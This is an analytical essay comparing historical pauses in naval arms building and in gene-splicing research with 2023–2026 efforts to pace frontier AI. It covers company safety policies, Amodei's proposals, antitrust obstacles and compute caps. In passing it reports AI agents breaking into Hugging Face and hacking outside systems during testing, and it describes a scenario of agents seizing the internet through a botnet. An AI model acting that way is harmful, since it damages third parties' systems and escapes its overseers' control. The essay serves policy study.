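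Arms Control Wonk goes too far in calling the ten-year holiday a "fiction" for this reason. The powers did stop building the most expensive ships, and Japan's prime minister told parliament that the conference had let him cut military spending. But Hughes was wrong to claim that the treaty "absolutely ends" the naval race.

The negotiators set the strictest limits on battleships, the weapon they understood best, shortly before battleships lost their importance. The limits on aircraft carriers were looser. The treaty classed existing carriers as "experimental", so navies could replace them at any age, and it let each power convert two ships due for scrapping into large carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both later launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor, where battleships were the main targets.

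A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed part of the gap by limiting cruisers. According to the Peace Economy Project, it allowed Britain 339,000 tons, the United States 323,500 and Japan 208,850, with at most 15, 18 and 12 heavy cruisers. Some of these limits were higher than what the navies already had. The treaty also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* reports that President Herbert Hoover estimated the treaty saved the United States $1 billion, and that naval officers in all three countries were furious.

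Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934. Britain and the United States refused its demand for an equal fleet, and the limits expired on 31 December 1936. Japan then built the *Yamato* class in great secrecy, at almost twice the old weight limit.

### Peace or postponement?

Maurer calls the Washington agreement "but a truce", since Japan attacked Pearl Harbor only twenty years after the conference. Costlow is more critical, arguing that the treaty merely confirmed cuts governments had already decided on. Britain, for instance, had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume there would be no great war for ten years. He also argues that the treaty helped weaken deterrence, because Congress hesitated to pay for ships the next agreement might ban. By 1941 Japanese leaders believed they had to strike before American rearmament overtook them.

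These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If governments were going to underfund their navies anyway, the treaty deserves little of the blame for weak fleets. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, made a similar point in his memoirs, writing that Congress and the president, with public support, had prevented the building of warships. Even in 1936, American plans did not aim to reach the strength the treaties allowed until 1942, so the treaty limits were not what was holding the navy back.

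The treaty probably had some effect, though. Harding felt strongly about finishing his six battlecruisers, and one of his speeches made Lloyd George want to build as many capital ships as he could. Without an agreement, some of those ships would probably have been built, and each would have been a reason to build another.

R Street objects that the treaty's limits favoured whichever power was willing to leave, because the others had planned their navies around those limits. The objection has some merit, but the two-year notice period also gave the other powers a warning, and the United States was slow to act on it.

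The more serious criticism is that the treaty fed Japanese resentment. On the day Japan accepted the 60 percent ratio, Katō Kanji, a senior Japanese naval officer, reportedly shouted that war with America had begun. But ship limits could do little about Japan's ambitions in China or the army's growing hold on its politics. Takahashi Korekiyo, the prime minister who had welcomed the savings in 1922, was still resisting naval spending as finance minister when rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. The treaty seems to have prevented a battleship race for about 15 years.

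### Eleven biologists ask for a pause

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people and spread.

The first pause involved only one laboratory. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, described a plan to put genes from such a virus into *E. coli*. A biologist at another laboratory objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. Other researchers kept developing the technique. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had used it to copy antibiotic-resistance genes and, with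 another of Berg's students, frog DNA. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), these advances soon eclipsed Berg's pause.

In July 1974 Berg tried again with ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, the letter asked only for careful thought. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

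Every laboratory complied with the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting them, so this means only that no breach came to light. In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They decided, over some prominent objections, that research should go ahead under strict rules. The original pause had lasted about seven months.

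The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The required precautions increased with the suspected danger, from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

The 1974 pause was easier to arrange than a halt to a commercial race would be. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and researchers from the leading ones had signed the letter, so a biologist who waited knew that the main rivals had promised to wait too. The NIH paid for most of the work and could withhold its money. Scientists earn credit by publishing, so they had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret. The researchers and their staff would also have been the first to catch any infection they created. The pause covered only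 two kinds of experiment and was to last only until a meeting early the next year.

### When gene splicing became a business

The commercial race began before the pause. Cohen reported the technique to Stanford's patent office in June 1974, a month before the letter appeared, and Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the pause. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, and several laboratories were soon racing to copy the gene for insulin.

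In early 1977 a UCSF laboratory in that race used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researchers discovered the breach on 4 February, kept working with the results, and destroyed them only later. A writer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech found a legal way around the strictest rules, which applied to genes taken from animals or humans, by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. Its bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978, ahead of rivals who worked with natural genes and so faced those rules. The guidelines had changed how people did the work, but they didn't bind privately funded research, and none of the laws that legislators proposed in the 1970s to regulate gene splicing passed. The NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978.

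Scheffler (2025) takes a more favorable view, arguing that the events around Asilomar helped make a commercial biotechnology industry possible. This is compatible with Yi's account, because companies may benefit from rules that reassure the public even while they look for ways around them.

The feared harms never appeared. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg wrote that researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The pause probably prevented little or no harm, but it was still a reasonable precaution, since nobody could have known this in 1974 and the delay was short. It is weak evidence about restraint under pressure, because the rules began to weaken once there was serious money to be made, and the danger turned out to be small enough that this did no harm.

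### What carries over to AI

Researchers have compared AI with both cases. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a study by Katja Grace that found parallels between AI and Asilomar, including new kinds of risk that are hard to reason about. As with gene splicing in 1974, only a handful of organisations can do the most advanced AI work, so few would need to agree to a pause.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is money. A battleship earned nothing, so a government that stopped building saved money at once, whereas an AI company that stops may lose customers and investors. No single funder has the hold over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that another Asilomar would work for disputes "beset with economic self-interest", though he was writing about stem cells and modified crops. An open letter in 2023 asked AI developers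 for a six-month pause, and the leading companies carried on. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that history offers little guidance on regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold, because few if any have existed.

R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Compute comes closest, since large data centres are about as hard to hide as shipyards, but it is a much less stable measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which cites the treaty's list of named ships as a precedent, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would after five years permit a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing when the cap was set. Limiting chips alone could therefore shift competition to better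 algorithms, much as limiting battleships shifted it to cruisers.

The other parties would also have less time to respond if someone quit an AI agreement. The battleship treaty's two years' notice was useful because a rival needed years to build a battleship. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, partly because the fastest builders have built a frontier data centre in about that time.

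The trouble over Japan's 60 percent ratio may be the closest parallel to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what researchers have learned from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. One of their conclusions is that rivals will not see a deal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. An agreement that froze American and Chinese AI at their present levels would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would have the same reason to resent it that Japan's admirals had.

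## AI companies that slow themselves

### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 50,000 people signed the call, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

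Among the heads of AI companies, only Musk signed, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, and he announced xAI that July. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July. Claude 2 was probably no more powerful than GPT-4, so the release didn't break the letter's terms, but Anthropic was plainly not waiting for other companies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have kept to part of the pause without changing its plans.

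Two months after the letter, the heads of all the major AI companies did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" but asked for no restrictions. In October 2025, another statement sought limits on superintelligence, and none of these executives had signed it by the end of that month.

### Promises to hold back a dangerous model

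Later in 2023, companies began to write down when they would delay their own models. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or copying itself across the internet. It promises not to release a model with such an ability until it has strong enough safeguards. A company that prepares the safeguards early may therefore never have to delay a release.

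These promises are voluntary, and a company can change them before they constrain it. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to define level 4 before any model reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete found that it had not fully kept that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the current one specified which abilities would trigger level 4. But Anthropic had also promised in the 2023 policy to provide detailed tests for the warning signs, and those were missing.

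Other changes made the companies' promises depend on what rivals did. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger point without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, and promised instead to delay only if it was both leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

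A company can fairly argue for such clauses, because holding back alone does little good if a rival releases something just as dangerous. But the clauses let a company relax its rules when a rival is careless, without requiring stricter rules when a rival is careful. The condition about leading is especially weak in a close race. If three companies are within a few months of each other, each can honestly believe that another is ahead, and then none has to wait.

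### Amodei's three steps

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 by mid-August, at least a quarter of them anonymous.

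The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, because society "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, although Deseret News summed up the letter as a call to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, which helps explain why so many senior people could sign. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's official statement, quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

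On 12 September Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for the title of *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that the time had come to do so. One reason was recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. The other was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

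He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone well, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and researchers can learn from it. This reasoning is sound for alignment research but not for everything else a pause might allow. One engineer who signed the 2023 letter wanted time to work out what policies were needed, and legislators could have started on that with GPT-4.

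Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
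3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can check the other.

A company can take the first step alone. The second needs its competitors, and the third needs governments that distrust each other.

### Support from rivals, refusal from governments

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right", though he doubted that research would slow. Such statements help somewhat in a trust dilemma, but they are easy to make, and none of the three named a training run he would delay.

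President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay, telling reporters at his resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played to a conference over a speakerphone, Trump called fears about AI "a hoax". Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China that the United States can win if the government keeps regulation light. Trump later said of that contest that "you're probably not going to have a second place" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*), a belief that makes almost any delay look too risky.

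Beijing also responded coldly. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused the American executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which draws on the Washington Post. The state-run Global Times, in *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call on AI*, called the proposal part of a "silent AI Cold War" meant to contain China. The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants Washington to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls, so Beijing would be joining a slowdown designed to leave it behind.

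### The White House accord

Trump wanted the companies to look responsible. On 29 September he and the leaders of six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term he now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

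The accord calls for four layers of control at every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
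4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no shared auditor or testing method for now, so each company can choose its own. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and does not limit how fast a company may go, so Gan's model predicts that it would not slow the race.

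The second layer works only if management listens. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside evaluator and a board committee would make such warnings harder to dismiss, and the accord extends both to companies that had not already promised them. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote as if the work were finished and credited the president.

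### What the companies actually delayed

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back different things since July. The table draws on *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight; KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*; and Amodei's second essay.

| | What the company held back | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, after the July break-in** | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next Astra model | Development |
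| **OpenAI, 28 September** | The rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Development |
| **Anthropic, November** | General release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Release |

OpenAI's first pause was a response to an accident: it halted the Astra rollout on 28 September. The next day, the company presented what Basu describes as a sweeping set of products to make AI more independent.

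Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident of its own to explain the delay. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works and that a thief would need in order to copy it. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

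Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week training delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its estimate is slightly too low.

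The estimate is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working while the big run is on hold. They can still test ideas on smaller models, improve existing ones, and use Claude to write their code. The run that starts in January will include whatever they learn by then, but the company will lose six weeks of help from the new model.

A calculation far simpler than the forecasters' own illustrates this. Suppose the new model would make research 5 percent faster. In 42 days without it, Anthropic would do 42 days' worth of research instead of 44.1. Making up the missing 2.1 days' worth at the higher speed would take two days. If the new model made research 50 percent faster, the same delay would set Anthropic back two weeks. Delays of this kind therefore set research back further as AI does more of it. Lifland expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, a 14-day wait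 before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, if the company continues it.

Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic customers if a rival has a better model in the meantime, and it lets a hundred people do about 600 weeks of safety work in total. But the forecasters' two or three days is far less than the extra year or two Amodei had argued for in September, before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

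Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models in the same weeks. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. Amazon released Ergo, a cheaper model that anyone can download, on 1 December. These releases came too soon to show how either company would respond to Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced only on 30 November. A better test will be whether any rival postpones its own next training run.

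Some critics think Amodei should go much further. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with Beijing. Amodei objects to a pause because he worries about authoritarian states, and because AI has great benefits and, he believes, can be built safely. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The worry about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and Amodei's case would rest on the benefits and his confidence that Anthropic can build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation for that confidence.

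### Evaluators inside the company

A pacing agreement would be hard to trust without embedded evaluators, although evaluators alone would not slow AI development. They could see a secret training run begin, which would shorten the delay before other companies detect it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that delay can cause an agreement to fail.

Amodei compares the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes his version look stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can give the bank orders. An AI evaluator is there by the company's agreement and can report a problem, but has no legal power to stop a training run.

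By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had committed to doing the same. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says the evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access the companies promised. Part of the problem, which arms inspectors also face, is that a company with nothing discreditable to hide still has trade secrets. Evaluators who move between rivals could carry the most valuable ones with them.

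The other worry is that evaluators may not be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic. The magazine also objects to METR, a research group that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

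This second connection is indirect and doesn't show that METR has been lenient with anyone, but a rival or a foreign government would want more assurance. A regulator could address both complaints by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all the companies, but this would require a law.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Amodei's second step may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts judge agreements between competitors under one of two rules. If competitors simply agree to produce less, a court applies the per se rule and condemns the agreement without examining its effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the benefits against the harm.

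A promise by AI companies to improve their models more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to produce less, and good intentions may not protect it from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that cheap bids would endanger the public.

Holland & Knight note that a court would view companies much more favourably if they invested together in safety research while each set its own timetable. That is sensible legal advice, but it steers companies towards agreements like the White House accord, which do not limit how fast they develop AI.

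The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, and asked for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements:

- Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.
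- Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.
- The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The weak point in their case is that companies can work together on safety without agreeing on speed, and the statements contain no mention of such an agreement. Even so, the suit may make executives more careful about discussing a slowdown.

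An antitrust waiver from Congress would remove the danger, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the biggest developers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver "a ruse".

Antitrust law permits other ways of slowing down. A company may slow down alone, as Anthropic did, and a rival that sees this may decide to do the same, provided the two haven't agreed on it. A government can also set the same limit for every company. Without such a limit, each company has to guess what the others will do, and this uncertainty is what makes a trust dilemma go wrong.

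### Is it all marketing?

Suspicion of Anthropic's motives began well before the essay. In October 2025 Sacks accused one of its co-founders, Jack Clark, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because a company as rich as Anthropic can afford audits and paperwork that would ruin a start-up. The timing also looked convenient, because the suggestion that a company's product might be too powerful to release could attract investors. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest such sale on record.

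Several observers who follow Anthropic think its leaders mean what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and attributed their quarrel with the White House to a real disagreement about what AI is. Alberto Romero, of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This would be an odd way to promote the company, though companies routinely list a wide range of risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits.

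Sincerity doesn't settle much. A rule that slowed every company equally would suit the one in front, whatever its chief executive's motives, and the danger from AI doesn't depend on why Amodei talks about it. It is more useful to look at what a company gives up when its rivals don't have to do the same. By that measure, Anthropic's pause in general releases is better evidence than its essays, because the company is holding back finished models it could sell. The pretraining delay is weaker evidence, since it seems to have slowed the company's progress so little.

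In response to the charge that a company that fears AI should not build it, Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

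Other developers copied Anthropic's safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within hours. But a company can write a framework or let evaluators in without slowing down. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that this also leads its rivals to go faster.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported that in early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their research had uncovered. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

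In a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. These measures slow the spread of the discoveries, but the companies did not announce a pause and remain free to make more.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a narrower and stronger version of Vinge's argument. If someone else is going to find a weakness in the codes that banks use, the banks need to know early enough to replace those codes. The NSA's interests are also mixed, because it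 protects American secrets but also breaks into foreign ones, which unpublished weaknesses make easier.

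## Proposed laws to limit the speed of AI development

The NSA could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research, but Congress has passed no law that limits how fast a company may develop AI. Most of the proposed laws target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. By August 2026 Anthropic's models were completing 26 percent of its AI research and development with only general direction from staff, up from 1 percent in March, InfoCom reports. The figures appear in a paper by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others. They want governments to prepare ways to control such an acceleration, including limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

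A law has to define what it limits, but AI companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some count any help from AI in improving models, while others count only AI that does the work entirely by itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the first definition but hasn't started under the second. The four main designs for a law differ in what they would limit.

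| | What it restricts | Who decides | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiting period** | Using a new model to build more capable ones, for a set time | Congress sets the length and an agency can extend it | Use the model secretly, or call the work safety research |
| **Cap on research compute** | The share of computing spent on making models more capable | Congress or an agency sets the share and auditors check it | Mislabel research, or run it on somebody else's chips |
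| **Safety case** | Training or using a model before the company has shown it is safe enough | A regulator judges each model | Write a persuasive case from weak tests |
| **Ban** | Building or owning systems with listed abilities | Congress lists the abilities; an agency and the courts apply the list | Hide an ability, or move the work abroad |

### How a waiting period would work

Amodei proposed a waiting period in his November essay as a "speed limit". It would work like this:

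1. A company finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, nobody may use that model to make future frontier models more capable. Researchers carry on with the older models.
3. Meanwhile, safety staff and embedded evaluators can study the new model.
4. When the period ends, the company may use the model for research, unless a government agency has extended the wait. Amodei would let the agency extend it substantially.

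The waiting period alone would not stop the company from selling the model on the first day, so customers might use it before the company's own researchers could.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains that the rule applies to any Anthropic model that advances the frontier and exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how far each version would push back two milestones:

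| | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

These estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs. For the longer period, the forecasters assume that the rule starts in January 2027, a date Congress will almost certainly miss, and that it covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades. The 14-day estimate assumes that the developer follows the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

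A wait of 60 to 90 days for every model adds up to a delay of only about two months because researchers can keep working with the old model during each wait. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the last. In a 75-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much as they would have done in 62.5 days with the new one, so they lose 12.5 days. Over five models, they would lose about two months. This is still far more than the two or three days that Lifland expects from Anthropic's six-week training delay, because the wait is repeated for every model.

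These laws would be hard to enforce. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which of its work counts as safety research, and an experiment that makes a model more reliable could easily be both safety and capabilities research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that a company could break almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. An inspector checking compliance with a waiting period therefore needs to know what all of a company's chips are doing.

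### Capping the computing used for research

An inspector with that information could also enforce a simpler rule, a limit on how much computing goes into research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would track this. It would log every job with the chip-hours used, the person responsible and the data involved, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. It would sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. Every two weeks or so it would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check them.

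In one example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. Under the proposed cap, research falls to 19 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent. The company keeps all its chips and has more computing power to sell, so a cap of this kind would cost it less revenue than a halt would.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Cutting research's share of computing from 64 to 15 percent reduces research computing by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, research computing returns to its old level after about 12 and a half months. It then grows as fast as before, so a fixed percentage causes only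 a one-time delay. To keep slowing research, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit total computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a limit on total computing and finds that halving the growth of computing also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. But the model excludes the feedback loop these laws are meant to control, in which AI improves its own software without more computing.

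Dean and Larsen admit that "capabilities" research is hard to define, and that their basic accounting would not reliably catch a company determined to cheat. Such a company could rent chips from a supplier outside the audit or label an experiment as safety work. It could also serve customers and then train on the resulting conversations, so their accounts list such use separately. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company with a 15 percent cap might use 21 percent undetected, 40 percent more research than the law allowed.

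*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests a tax that rises with the amount of computing a company uses for research, a hard cap on that computing, and a separate limit on any single training run in case a company evades the cap. A tax lets a company keep paying for the experiments it values most, but in a race, the company that expects to gain the most from winning will pay the most and slow down the least.

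### Permission that depends on a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Under a safety-case rule, a company may not train or deploy a model beyond a certain level of ability until a regulator accepts its case. Amodei wants a similar rule alongside the waiting period, which would let the government block a model's release, or even its use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

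In principle this is the best targeted of the four designs, because it holds back only models that nobody has shown to be safe, while a compute cap slows careful and careless companies alike. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block a model, but he prefers a compute cap as the main way to slow down. An auditor can check compliance with a cap by counting chip-hours, whereas Lifland thinks that, with the present science of risk assessment, decisions to block a model would inevitably rest on contested judgements.

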